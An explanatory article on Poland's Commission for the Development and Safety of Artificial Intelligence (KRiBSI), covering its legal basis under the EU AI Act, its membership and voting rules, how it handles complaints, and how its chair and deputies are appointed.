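# KRiBSI, Poland's Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence

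## What the Commission is for and why Poland created a new body

The Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji, or KRiBSI) is the Polish authority that supervises the market for AI systems. Its seven members decide whether companies and public bodies in Poland obey the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, and they can fine those that do not. Parliament created the Commission in the Act of 3 July 2026 on artificial intelligence systems (the Polish Act). KRiBSI is separate from the European Commission, the EU's executive.

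The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state. It bans some uses of AI, sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk (in medicine, transport or border control, for instance) and leaves most enforcement to national authorities. Poland had to decide who would enforce it, and created the Commission as a new authority despite doubts from the Prime Minister's Chancellery.

### What Article 70 requires

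Article 70 of the AI Act requires every member state to have two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems on the market and can order corrections or withdrawals and impose fines. A notifying authority approves and monitors conformity assessment bodies, the outside organisations that test certain systems against the Act's requirements. One market surveillance authority in each country must also act as the single point of contact on the Act for the public, other member states and EU bodies.

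The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 70* requires the authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". States must give them adequate money, equipment and staff. The permanent staff must understand AI technology, data processing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. States must reassess the skills and resources the authorities need every year, and report on the authorities' resources to the European Commission every two years.

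Each member state may "establish or designate" its own authorities. A recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* lets governments appoint "any kind of public entity", and they have chosen many different kinds. In April 2026 the list of contact points on the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* had entries for only eight of the 27 member states, including a cybersecurity agency in Italy, a consumer protection centre in Latvia and a communications regulator in Lithuania. Poland had no entry, eight months after the deadline of 2 August 2025. The European Commission may open infringement proceedings against a state that misses the deadline.

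### What the Commission does

The Polish Act makes the Commission the market surveillance authority for AI systems and the single point of contact. Article 6 of the official text, Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), lists seventeen tasks covering supervision, guidance and support for innovation.

As a supervisor, the Commission monitors compliance with the AI Act and the Polish Act, issues decisions on infringements and keeps a register of complaints. The public can complain to it about AI systems, as TVP Info reported when the government adopted the bill. The Commission also works to counter security threats in AI systems and exchanges information with its counterparts abroad.

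The Commission mainly gives guidance through general explanations of the law and individual opinions. The explanations are open to everyone and bind nobody. An individual opinion answers one applicant's question, under the procedure in Articles 9 to 15 of the Dziennik Ustaw text. The applicant pays 150 złoty, describes a situation or a plan, and states its own view of what the law requires. The Commission has 30 days to answer, or 60 in especially complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the applicant's view becomes the opinion. An opinion binds the Commission on the facts described, and an applicant who relied on it cannot suffer for that if the Commission later changes it. The Commission gives no opinion on facts already before another authority or a court. The missed-deadline rule makes staffing urgent, because an overstretched Commission could be bound by applicants' own readings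 of the AI Act.

IAB Polska, an association of the online advertising industry, feared that such powers would fragment EU law if every member state published its own interpretations. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, which drafted the Polish Act, replied in *Tabela uwag do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji (UC71)*, its table of comments and replies on the February 2025 draft. The ministry said the Commission must take account of recommendations from the European AI Board, where the member states coordinate. Parliament kept that duty in Article 8.

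Ministers must send the Commission their draft laws and policy documents on AI for comment, and it may submit its view to a court in an AI case when the public interest requires it. To support innovation, it sets up regulatory sandboxes, where firms test systems under supervision. It also runs educational programmes, proposes legislation to the minister and publishes examples of good practice by 31 March each year.

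The Commission does not oversee some of the state's most sensitive uses of AI. Article 2 of the act, as published in Dziennik Ustaw, excludes national defence, the special services (including the civilian and military intelligence and counter-intelligence agencies) and scientific research short of testing in real-world conditions. The Prime Minister, or the minister who coordinates the special services, checks how those services use AI. The government wrote in the *Uzasadnienie*, the explanatory memorandum it sent to the Sejm (the lower house of parliament) as print 2443, that it intended to keep the special services entirely outside the Commission's jurisdiction.

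The bill also left the detailed supervision of high-risk systems to later legislation, which the government said would involve other regulators in their own sectors. The government attributed the delay to the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that was changing both the rules for those systems and the dates they would take effect. When NSZZ, a trade union, asked for safeguards for employees whose employers use AI, the Ministry of Digital Affairs (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji) replied in its table of responses that it would consider rules on high-risk systems separately.

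### A new body or an existing regulator

The government's main argument for a new body concerned expertise. In the Sejm memorandum, it reported that the ministry had found no Polish institution with the legal status, constitutional role and staff that Article 70 requires. It argued that Poland has few specialists in the required fields, and that dividing the work would make public bodies compete for them. It added that EU law had recently given heavy new duties to the obvious candidates, the offices for competition and consumer protection (UOKiK), electronic communications (UKE) and personal data protection (UODO). Most respondents to an open pre-consultation in April 2024 had favoured a new authority.

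The Prime Minister's Chancellery disagreed, according to a comment in the Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji table from URPL, the office that registers medicines and medical devices. URPL wrote that the Chancellery rejected the claim that no existing body had the right status, since the heads of UODO, UOKiK and UKE all held comparable positions, and asked the ministry to show that a new institution would work better than giving the job to one of those offices. The ministry's reply to URPL covered the number of seats on the Commission and the timetable for high-risk systems but did not address the Chancellery's objection or request.

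That challenge exposes a gap in the government's reasoning. A shortage of experts is a good reason to gather them in one place, but they could have been gathered at UKE or UOKiK. The cost argument has the same gap. In the Sejm memorandum, the government compared one new body with a scheme that spread supervision over several existing ones, and concluded that taxpayers would pay for duplication because each body would need the full range of specialists. Enlarging a single existing regulator would also have avoided that duplication.

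Other countries have taken both routes. Spain, which the Polish government cited as its precedent, created a new agency, AESIA. It has had full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025, El Plural reported in *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026). The Spanish government's wider bill on AI governance was still before parliament in June 2026, according to ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026). Germany chose its existing network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The German law passed in June 2026, ntv reported in *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026). At the end of July, the agency announced in *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026) that it was immediately taking on the central role in implementing the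 AI Act.

Comparison with Germany suggests, roughly, that creating a new body delayed Poland by about three months. Poland published its law in the same week as the German announcement, but the Sejm did not choose the Commission's chair until 18 September, and the Commission reported a first meeting on its website only by 2 November. Most of Poland's delay arose earlier, while the ministry was drafting the law. The AI Act's bans had applied since 2 February 2025 and the penalties for breaking them since 2 August 2025. Germany was just as late with its own law, so the decision to create a new body explains little of Poland's delay. Polish officials were still gathering advice in September 2026, when AESIA received them in A Coruña under a European project on applying the AI Act, as Código Cero reported in *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026).

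The government argued in the Sejm memorandum that the digital affairs minister could not supervise AI because the AI Act requires an authority independent of the government administration. Ireland has read the requirement less strictly. Its Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment is the contact point on the European Commission's list, a role that Article 70 reserves for a market surveillance authority. Even on the Polish reading, the argument rules out a minister but not the existing regulators UOKiK, UKE and UODO. It is also hard to reconcile with the final design, in which the ministry provides KRiBSI's staff and offices.

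PIIT, the information technology industry chamber, had a different worry about independence. In its *Stanowisko do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji (UC71)* (2025), it asked for a professional authority made up of the Commission's own employees. Public bodies would keep the right to propose candidates, and business organisations, academia and non-governmental organisations would gain it. PIIT thought this would bring in varied skills and avoid conflicts of interest. Parliament instead left four seats to nominees of other regulators.

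The Commission's name puts development before safety. The government wanted it to police the market, strengthen the Polish AI industry and advise the rest of the state. The business side complained that the draft did too little to promote the industry. PARP, the state agency for enterprise development, said in the Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji table that the bill concentrated on regulation, and it suggested paying for small firms' certification and giving tax relief to companies that invest in lawful AI. The ministry pointed to free entry to the sandboxes for small and medium-sized firms. PTI (2024), the Polish Information Processing Society, argued that the bill contained so little about AI itself that its title should announce the creation of the Commission.

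The opposite risk is that an authority responsible for an industry's growth will hesitate to punish companies in it. The AI Act accepts some of that risk, since Article 70 allows supervisors to advise firms, particularly small ones. In Poland, this problem is most likely to arise with the Commission's individual opinions. If someone complains about a system that the Commission has already declared lawful, the Commission must judge the complaint while bound by its earlier opinion.

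### Overlapping powers and UODO's claim

The Commission's responsibilities also overlap with those of existing regulators. URPL, Poland's medical device authority, gave the most concrete example. Software that analyses diagnostic images can be both a medical device and an AI system, so two authorities would examine the same product, probably using the same documents. A manufacturer might have to report a serious incident twice and could receive conflicting instructions. URPL warned in the Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji table that Poland would be the only EU country whose medical device authority had no say over the AI in those devices. The ministry postponed the matter to its later work on high-risk systems, and the Polish Act requires the Commission to cooperate with URPL.

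KRiBSI's remit also overlaps with that of the EU. Pracodawcy RP, an employers' organisation, objected that only EU institutions may regulate general-purpose AI models, the broad models on which other firms build their products. The European Commission also says its AI Office supervises the rules for such models. Article 3 of the Polish Act, as published in Dziennik Ustaw, applies the Act's provisions on AI systems to these models unless the Act states otherwise, but the Act covers them only within the scope of the EU's AI Act.

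UODO, Poland's data protection authority, pressed its case longest. The October 2024 draft would have given it a seat on the Commission, but its president, Mirosław Wróblewski, objected to a voting seat in a letter to the digital affairs minister. He argued that EU law requires a data protection authority to be free of outside influence, so his representative could only advise or observe when another body made decisions. The ministry removed the seat from the next draft.

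Wróblewski did want powers for UODO itself. Article 74(8) of the AI Act covers market surveillance of high-risk systems in law enforcement, border control, the courts and democratic processes, and he held that it required Poland to give this role to its data protection authority. The provision, as he summarised it in his letter, also permits another authority that meets the same conditions under the EU directive on data protection in policing. His reading nonetheless had support from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. In July 2024 it recommended that states give them this role and consider them for other high-risk systems too.

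Wróblewski's other concern was contradictory rulings. Most AI systems process personal data, and a single event can be both a serious incident under the AI Act and a data breach under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Two authorities might then reach different conclusions on the same facts, and two different courts might hear the appeals. He also noted that when the Commission sets a penalty, it considers whether another authority has already fined the company for the same conduct, but not whether one is about to. He asked for a procedure to settle disputes over jurisdiction. The ministry replied in the Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji table that UODO would handle cases under the GDPR and the Commission cases under the AI Act, and that a disputes procedure was premature because nobody could yet tell what disputes would arise. Under this division, a company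 whose chatbot breaks both laws still faces two investigations.

By April 2026 the two sides had moved closer. In a letter to the Sejm's Chancellery, Wróblewski welcomed the removal of a clause that had offered UODO only cooperation on the Article 74(8) systems. He was also satisfied with UODO's right to attend the Commission's meetings without a vote, which it has because the ministry added it in May 2025 to the list of national authorities that protect fundamental rights under Article 77 of the AI Act. He still complained that the bill did not explain how UODO and the Commission should work together on sandboxes, and that a new clause in the data protection statute only required them to cooperate. Parliament left the wording on sandboxes essentially unchanged.

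### From first draft to law

The ministry's first draft is dated 15 October 2024. Krajowa Izba Gospodarcza, the national chamber of commerce, responded negatively in its *Opinia Krajowej Izby Gospodarczej do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2024), calling the draft ill-suited to the market. PIIT's *Stanowisko do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji (UC71)* (2024) complained that the ministry had assembled it from pieces of several other market-supervision laws. After this round, the ministry added the sandboxes and trimmed the inspectors' powers, making remote inspection the norm. A second draft followed on 10 February 2025 and drew new objections. IAB Polska's *Uwagi do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji (UC71)* (2025), for example, protested against the access inspectors would have to customers' content in the cloud. The ministry produced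 a further draft in September 2025.

The cabinet adopted the bill on 31 March 2026, and the Sejm passed it on 11 June. The Senate, the upper house, proposed 25 amendments on 25 June, and the Sejm completed its work on 3 July, which is the Act's official date. After the president signed the Act, the government published it on 27 July as item 1003 in the Journal of Laws. It took effect in stages, in August and late October.

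## Who sits on the Commission and how it decides

### The seven seats

The Commission consists of a chair, two deputy chairs and one nominee each from four regulators: UOKiK (competition and consumer protection), KNF (financial supervision), KRRiT (broadcasting) and UKE (electronic communications). Parliament appoints the chair, currently Pamela Krzypkowska, a former department director at the ministry. The chair appoints her deputies after an open competition. Each of the seven members has one vote.

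Each regulator has expertise in a market where the Commission will have to work. KNF supervises banks and insurers, and Article 20 of the Dziennik Ustaw text requires the Commission to cooperate with it on financial institutions' high-risk systems. UOKiK handles product safety as well as consumer law, and cooperates with the Commission on AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. KRRiT covers AI-generated images, sound and video at broadcasters and video-sharing platforms. UKE regulates telecommunications, but it is the only one of the four that Article 20 does not list as a cooperating body.

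The nominees receive travel and hotel costs but no pay, while the chair and deputies draw salaries. Article 19 makes all seven independent in their work on the Commission, so nominees have no legal duty to vote as the regulators that nominated them wish. The Polish Act does little to protect that independence. It sets no term of office, qualifications or removal procedure for nominees, whereas the chair and deputies serve five-year terms and must have a substantial record in AI. The Act does not specify whether a regulator such as UOKiK could replace its nominee just before a vote on which they disagree.

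Conflict-of-interest rules are also lighter for nominees. Article 36 bars every member from owning shares in companies the Commission supervises, sitting on their boards or working for them. Only the chair and deputies must also give up party and trade union membership and almost all other employment. Nominees can keep their regular jobs, and this Act does not stop them from joining a party, although their home institutions' rules may.

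Four of the seven votes carry no expertise requirement, which is hard to reconcile with the government's main reason for creating a new body, the shortage of AI experts. KRRiT unanimously chose one of its own members, Marzena Paczuska, on 19 October 2026, according to Wirtualnemedia.pl's *Była szefowa "Wiadomości" z KRRiT trafi do nowej państwowej komisji ds. AI* (2026). She once ran *Wiadomości*, a news programme on the public broadcaster TVP. That background is useful in a case about synthetic video but less obviously so in one about software that ranks job applicants, where nominees will have to rely on the chair, the deputies and the staff.

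### Attending without a vote

UODO, the data protection authority, can take part in the Commission's work but cannot vote. The Commission must cooperate with it on sandboxes that involve personal data, and UODO's president can give opinions on data processing to the Commission and to the firms in the sandboxes. UODO can also attend meetings as one of the fundamental-rights bodies listed under Article 77 of the AI Act.

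The chair draws up and updates the list of those bodies, so UODO's right to attend formally depends on her. She could hardly remove it, because the AI Act defines the category by what an authority does, and the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in EU law. If UODO were removed, the chair could still invite it to advise under Article 19, which covers any public body whose responsibilities relate to the agenda.

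Fundamental-rights bodies can ask the Commission to inspect a company or open proceedings, but they take no part in deciding the case. If the Commission finds during proceedings that a system endangers fundamental rights, it must tell these bodies promptly.

Ministers who head government departments may also send representatives, who can speak but not vote. Article 19 makes no exception for meetings about individual cases, even when the system belongs to a ministry. The duty of confidentiality also covers these representatives.

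The chair may also invite outside "persons with specialist knowledge". In February 2025 the industry chamber PIIT asked for the provision to refer instead to experts in the sense used in administrative procedure, because a company can ask to have such an expert excluded for bias. Parliament kept the looser phrase.

### How the seats changed between drafts

The ministry revised the list of outside members several times. Its October 2024 draft had places for UODO and the Human Rights Commissioner, Poland's ombudsman. PIIT (2024) also welcomed the participation of KNF, UKE and the energy regulator URE, which it expected to improve information exchange with supervisors of regulated markets.

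The draft of 10 February 2025 had no seats for UODO or the Human Rights Commissioner, but it did have seats for the Children's Ombudsman and the head of URPL, the medicines and medical devices office. PIIT saw no reason to seat the Children's Ombudsman while removing the Human Rights Commissioner, and doubted that enough AI systems would concern medicine to justify a permanent seat for URPL. It also complained that nobody knew the criteria for choosing the members.

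By spring 2026, when the cabinet took up the bill, the Children's Ombudsman and URPL had also lost their places. TVP Info at that time listed the presidents of UOKiK and UKE themselves as members, alongside representatives of KNF and KRRiT. The enacted text lets all four institutions name a member, so the two presidents can send someone else. This probably makes regular attendance easier, since the head of a large office has little time for a second role. It may also weaken the member's position, because nobody at UOKiK could have recalled its own president from the Commission, and a nominee doesn't have that protection.

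The successive changes removed every member whose main job is to defend individual rights. Of the remaining members, KRRiT comes closest to that role, because the Polish constitution requires it to safeguard free speech. The Human Rights Commissioner and the Children's Ombudsman may still propose candidates for the Social Council, the Commission's advisory body.

In February 2025 PIIT asked for the Commission to add members nominated by business, academia and non-governmental organisations. It argued that without science and business, the Commission would serve the safety of AI but not its development. KIGEiT (2025), the electronics and telecommunications chamber, similarly complained that the members under the same draft came mainly from public inspection bodies.

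PIIT also doubted that delegated members could act independently of their home institutions, or that without extra pay they would find the time to follow the technology and settle unprecedented cases. It predicted that they would at best advise the chair and deputies, and that it would become unclear who was responsible.

A good argument against giving employers seats is that the Commission fines companies, so an employers' nominee would vote on penalties for firms that the nominating organisation represents. Article 36 would in any case exclude most people who currently work in the industry. Seats for scientists and non-governmental organisations would be less of a problem, and neither the conflict-of-interest rules nor the need for expertise explains why they have none. Parliament gave all three groups the right to propose candidates for the Social Council, which can ask the Commission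 to open proceedings but has no vote in them.

### Votes and attendance

The voting rules give the nominees a majority, which fits badly with PIIT's prediction about them. Under Article 21, the Commission takes every decision by resolution, in an open vote, with at least five members present. A resolution needs only a simple majority, which in Polish usage means more votes for than against, not counting abstentions. In a tie, the vote of the chair or a deputy she has designated decides. The table covers the case where the chair and deputies vote as one group and the nominees as another.

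| Members present | Chair and deputies | Nominees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 4 | Nominees win 4–3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | Tie, which the chair decides |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | Nominees win 4–2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | Chair and deputies win 3–2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | Nominees win 3–2 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | Nominees win 4–1 |

A meeting of five or more members can be made up in 29 different ways. If each side voted as a bloc, the nominees would win in 19 of them and the chair's side in 10. Real votes will seldom split this way, because the four regulators oversee different markets and have little reason to vote together. But at full attendance the unpaid, part-time nominees can outvote the three people who run the Commission, whereas if one nominee were absent, the three would prevail. If PIIT was right that the nominees lack time, the chair's side will win more often than its number of seats suggests.

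The chair and deputies need two nominees to reach five, and the nominees need at least one of the three leaders, so either group could block a decision by staying away. Only the chair convenes meetings, and the Act gives the other members no right to demand one, though the Commission's own rules of procedure could add such a right.

Recusals can also change the result. The whole Commission decides whether the chair or a deputy must withdraw from a meeting, but the chair alone decides about a nominee. She could turn a 4–3 defeat at a full meeting into a 3–3 tie, which she wins, by excluding one opposing nominee. Article 24 limits this power to cases in which the nominee is a party, so she could rarely use it. The general code of administrative procedure, which fills gaps in the Act, has broader recusal rules.

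Until the chair appoints deputies, she and the four nominees make up exactly the five members needed for a decision, so one illness or recusal stops every decision. Appointing deputies will probably take some time, because the panel that recruits them includes a representative of the Social Council, and the Commission must first choose the Council's members. On 2 November 2026, KRiBSI's home page carried a call for candidates to the Council.

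The same page reported the Commission's first meeting but gave no date. It included a picture captioned as showing the members, without naming them. The chair had until 11 November to convene the meeting. KRRiT filled its seat only on 19 October, so the meeting probably took place in the following two weeks. If the deputies' posts were still empty, the Commission could have adopted resolutions only with Krzypkowska, Paczuska and the nominees of UOKiK, KNF and UKE all present.

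### A complaint from filing to appeal

An invented case shows how often the Commission needs those five members. Suppose an employee of a large call centre in Łódź discovers that her employer's software scores the emotions in her voice. The AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The example is realistic because Krzypkowska, as the candidate for chair, announced that the first inspections would cover emotion scoring at work and apps that "undress" people, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026).

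The employee files her complaint electronically, or on paper if she cannot. She describes the system, the facts and why she thinks the company has broken the law, and names the company if she can. The Commission enters the complaint in its register. It may consult UODO, because voice recordings can be personal data. The Act sets no deadline for this first assessment. Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026) reported that complaints were already arriving by 30 September. The provisions on inspections, proceedings and fines took effect only on 28 October.

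The Commission might begin with an inspection, which ministry employees usually carry out remotely. If the inspection or the complaint indicates a possible infringement, the Commission opens proceedings. A single member can also ask it to open them, which lets each nominee raise problems from the market their home regulator oversees. The proceedings may last six months from the day the company receives the order opening them.

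Only the company is a party. The employee who complained is not, and this limits her influence over everything that follows.

If the Commission reasonably suspects an infringement, it can issue a warning that sets out how the company should return to compliance. Here it might tell the call centre to switch off the scoring and inform its staff. The company has 21 days to report what it has done. If it ignores the warning, the Commission can order it to inform the people affected, alert other authorities and publish the fact on its website.

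The company can settle under Articles 70 to 76 of the Dziennik Ustaw text if it ends the infringement and discloses all the important circumstances, including who else took part. In return, the Commission can cut the fine by 20 to 70 per cent. The range rises to 30 to 90 per cent for a company that stopped the infringement and reported itself before proceedings began, and in exceptional circumstances the Commission may waive the penalty. By settling, the company gives up its right to appeal. If the talks fail, the Commission cannot use new information from the company's statements as evidence against it.

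The Act rules out a settlement if the conduct led to a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These exclusions come from the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which also covers breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The Act leaves those breaches out, so the call centre could settle even though the ban it broke exists largely to protect such rights.

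If there is no settlement, the Commission issues a decision finding the infringement and ordering the company to remove its effects within 14 days. It then considers a fine, taking into account whether the company complied. For a banned practice, the AI Act allows a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, and for a large company the higher limit applies. The Commission may later reduce the fine by 10 to 50 per cent if the company carries out the steps in the warning within three months and nobody died or suffered serious injury.

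The company has one month to appeal to the Court of Competition and Consumer Protection, a division of the Warsaw Regional Court, for a fee of 1,000 złoty. It files the appeal through the Commission, which has 14 days to change its own decision if it accepts the company's arguments. An appeal suspends payment of the fine. The court can dismiss the appeal, or annul or change the decision and rule on the merits itself. The employee cannot appeal if the Commission rejects her complaint or settles with the company on generous terms, because under Article 115 only the Commission and the company are parties to the court case.

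Without a settlement in this case, the members would have voted at least four times: to open proceedings, to issue the warning, to find the infringement and to impose the fine. They cannot delegate any of these votes to staff. Each vote needs five members, so an absence can delay a case at any stage while the six-month limit runs.

### Urgent cases and votes without a meeting

The Commission has much less time to deal with dangerous systems. If it has sufficient reason to believe that a system poses a risk under Article 63, it opens proceedings on its own initiative and must finish them within seven days. If it finds a direct threat to life, health, safety or fundamental rights, it can order the operator to stop using the system or withdraw it, with immediate effect. Disobeying the order is an offence punishable by a fine or restriction of liberty (usually community service).

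The chair cannot issue such an order herself, even provisionally. She must assemble five members within seven days, and until the deputies take office she needs every member. The Act has no rule for what happens if that deadline passes. The Commission could presumably continue under the ordinary procedure, but the dangerous system would remain in use in the meantime.

Remote meetings make the deadline easier to meet. Article 22 requires a connection that lets members speak and vote in real time and protects confidential information. The article also treats people who join online as participants, so they should count towards the five.

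Written voting is harder to reconcile with the attendance rule. Article 21 allows the Commission to work by circulating documents but requires five members to be "present" for a resolution. A practical reading would count five returned votes as five members present. A company facing a fine could argue for the literal reading and ask the court to annul a resolution adopted by correspondence. The Commission can reduce that risk by defining presence in its rules of procedure, or avoid it by deciding fines and withdrawal orders only at live meetings, online if necessary.

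Written votes also leave out the people who attend meetings without a vote. UODO and the other fundamental-rights bodies have the right to take part in meetings, but there is no meeting when the Commission decides by correspondence. The duty to keep minutes also applies to meetings.

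## How the chair and deputies are chosen and removed

Under Article 28 of the Dziennik Ustaw text, the Sejm elects the chair for a five-year term with the Senate's consent, and nobody can serve more than two terms. This is the Commission's most influential appointment because the chair convenes meetings, breaks ties and appoints the two deputy chairs.

### Electing the chair

The Senate has a month to vote after it receives the Sejm's resolution. If it does not vote in that time, the Act counts this as consent. Article 28 does not specify what happens if the Senate rejects a candidate. Presumably the Sejm has to hold another election.

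The chair must be a Polish citizen with a master's degree, a significant record in AI and at least three years in management at organisations that work in information technology. The chair must also have an impeccable reputation and no conviction for an intentional crime. In 2024 Krajowa Izba Gospodarcza, the chamber of commerce, asked for criteria that would admit people from the humanities, because AI is so widely used. Under the Act the degree can be in any subject, but the management requirement probably excludes most philosophers and human rights lawyers.

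The Act sets no special majority for the Sejm's vote, so a coalition that controls both houses can choose the chair alone. Three members of the Sejm's digital affairs committee proposed a three-fifths majority in a minority motion, included in the Sejm's *Sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii* (2026). That threshold would usually force a governing coalition to find support among its opponents, but Parliament did not adopt it.

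### The prime minister's choice in the 2024 draft

Under the ministry's draft of October 2024, the prime minister would have chosen the chair from candidates selected by a qualification committee. Krajowa Izba Gospodarcza thought the ministry had copied this model from the financial supervision authority, KNF, and called it opaque. The committee could have put forward a single name, leaving the prime minister no real choice, and the draft did not say whether he could refuse.

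The chamber wanted the committee to present two or three candidates and explain its assessment of each. It also asked for committee members who understood how AI systems work, with at least one each from science, business and civil society.

By 2 June 2026, when the digital affairs committee reported on the bill to the Sejm, the bill no longer gave the prime minister this role and instead provided for election by the Sejm with the Senate's consent. Parliament later added the one-month limit for the Senate.

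The change was most likely meant to make the commission more independent. The government had argued for a body outside its administration, and a chair chosen by the prime minister would have been hard to reconcile with that. The chamber of commerce's criticism does not explain the change, because the chamber wanted to give the prime minister a wider choice, not to take the decision away from him.

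In the 2024 draft, a committee would have assessed candidates' experience and knowledge before any politician chose between them. A drawback of the Act is that it has no such stage for the chair and leaves members of parliament to judge whether a candidate's record in AI is significant. It keeps a competition only for the deputy chairs.

### Removal and vacancies

The Sejm can remove the chair before the end of her term on six grounds, listed in Article 30:

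- a final conviction for an intentional crime or intentional fiscal offence
- a ban on holding senior or especially responsible posts in state bodies
- a breach of the conflict-of-interest rules in Articles 35 and 36
- resignation
- loss of Polish citizenship
- an illness of more than three months that leaves her unable to do the job

The Senate must consent to a removal too, and its silence for a month again counts as agreement.

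Poor performance and unpopular decisions are not grounds for dismissing the chair. She reports to the Sejm by 31 March each year, but its members cannot dismiss her because they dislike the report. These limits protect her well against a government that objects to her rulings.

The conflict-of-interest ground is the most open to abuse. Article 35 forbids public activity incompatible with the dignity of the post, and Article 36 forbids anything that might raise a suspicion of bias. A hostile majority could interpret either phrase broadly, although only the Social Council can request removal on this ground.

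A chair who resigns stays in office until the Sejm votes to remove her and the Senate either agrees or does not decide within its one-month limit.

A chair whose term expires stays on until parliament appoints a successor. This avoids a gap, but the Act doesn't limit how long the chair can stay. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner also needs the support of both houses, and when Adam Bodnar's term as Commissioner ended in September 2020, they could not agree on a replacement. He stayed until July 2021. By then the Constitutional Tribunal had struck down the rule that let him stay, relying on the five-year term that the constitution sets for the Commissioner. The constitution sets no term for the chair of KRiBSI, so the same reasoning would not apply directly to her.

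If the chair dies or the Sejm removes her, the digital affairs minister decides under Article 29 which deputy chair runs the Commission until parliament appoints a new chair. The minister can choose only between the two deputies whom the previous chair appointed, but the choice still matters because the acting chair convenes meetings and breaks ties. The Act sets no deadline for electing a permanent chair, so a governing majority that liked the minister's choice would have little reason to elect one quickly.

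Article 29 also works only if there are deputy chairs. If the chair died before appointing any, the minister would have nobody to name. Nobody else could convene a meeting or appoint deputy chairs, so the Commission could probably do nothing until both houses agreed on a new chair.

### The competition for deputy chairs

Deputy chairs serve five-year terms and must meet the same requirements as the chair, but the two-term limit does not apply to them. Articles 31 to 33 require an open competition. The chair publishes a notice at the ministry and in the Commission's online public information bulletin, and candidates have at least 21 days to apply.

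A panel of five then assesses the candidates' professional experience, knowledge and management skills. The chair names two of the panel's members, one of whom leads it. The Social Council, the president of the data protection office UODO and the president of the Polish Academy of Sciences each name one. All five must have knowledge and experience of AI or law. The panel can also have an outside expert carry out the assessment.

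The panel selects and ranks up to three candidates, and the chair makes the final choice. The Act does not require her to follow the ranking. It also sets no minimum number of candidates, so the panel could give her only one name. Krajowa Izba Gospodarcza had found the same flaw in the 2024 procedure for choosing the chair. If she fills both deputy posts from one competition, she can reject only one person, even from a full list of three.

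Outside members were a late addition to the panel. The text that the digital affairs committee sent to the Sejm had the chair appoint a panel of at least three experts and gave no other institution the right to name any of them. The three members who had asked for a three-fifths majority also proposed a panel of five, with only one chosen by the chair. The other four would have come from the Social Council, UODO, the Academy of Sciences and the Human Rights Commissioner.

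The Commissioner's office did not want the seat. The ministry wrote to it on 2 June 2026 about new wording for the article, and the deputy commissioner, Trociuk (2026), replied the next day that the role was hard to reconcile with the Commissioner's constitutional independence. If an unsuccessful applicant complained to the Commissioner about the competition, he would be investigating a procedure in which his own representative had taken part.

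Parliament kept the other three outside seats on the panel and gave the chair a second seat. If the panel decides by majority, her two representatives need only one more vote to control the shortlist. Still, UODO has a say in who fills two of the Commission's seven seats, even though it has no vote on the Commission.

The panel cannot be complete until the Commission has chosen the Social Council. The chair could probably save some time by advertising the posts while the Council is still forming, because Article 31 does not require her to appoint the panel first.

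### Whether the chair can dismiss a deputy

The Act's chapter on the Commission's organisation contains no grounds for removing a deputy chair. Article 34 provides only that the chair and deputies are employed "by appointment" within the meaning of the Labour Code. Under Article 70 of the Code, the body that appointed such an employee can dismiss them at any time, even if another law gives them a fixed term. A labour court cannot order their reinstatement.

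The chair has the same form of employment, but the specific list of grounds for dismissal in Article 30 should prevail over the Code's general rule. No such list applies to her deputies, so on the most natural reading she can dismiss either of them without giving a reason.

A dismissed deputy could make two arguments against that reading. First, Article 28 says the Sejm "appoints and removes" the chair, while Article 31 says only that the chair appoints her deputies, which might mean that Parliament chose not to let her remove them. Second, Article 19 makes deputy chairs independent, which would mean little if the chair could end a five-year term whenever she liked. The AI Act's requirement that supervisors be independent supports this second argument. A court might accept it, but the Labour Code deals with fixed terms so directly that a deputy could not count on winning.

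A deputy who regularly sides with the regulators' nominees against the chair risks losing a salaried post, so the chair and her deputies are more likely to vote together than their formal independence suggests. The chair is somewhat restrained by the need to hold a competition to replace a deputy she dismisses. Her side would be a vote short until a new panel had met and produced a shortlist, and the panel might not select the person she wanted.

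Parliament could have avoided the problem by extending the list in Article 30 to deputy chairs.

### The first selection

The Act did not say who could nominate the chair. On 4 September 2026 the Sejm therefore changed its rules of procedure to let its Marshal (the speaker) or 35 of its 460 members nominate a candidate (Łozińska, 2026, *Kto pokieruje komisją ds. sztucznej inteligencji?*, in the newspaper Dziennik Gazeta Prawna). Nominations closed on 14 September.

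Civil society organisations worried that the chair would be chosen out of public view. In *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (10 September 2026), the transparency group Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska and 21 other organisations asked the speakers of both houses of parliament to publish the list of candidates and hold a public hearing, where candidates would present their experience and plans and answer questions from the public. Watchdog Polska argued that the first chair would strongly influence how Poland applied the new rules, and that an open process would make it more likely that an independent and qualified chair was chosen.

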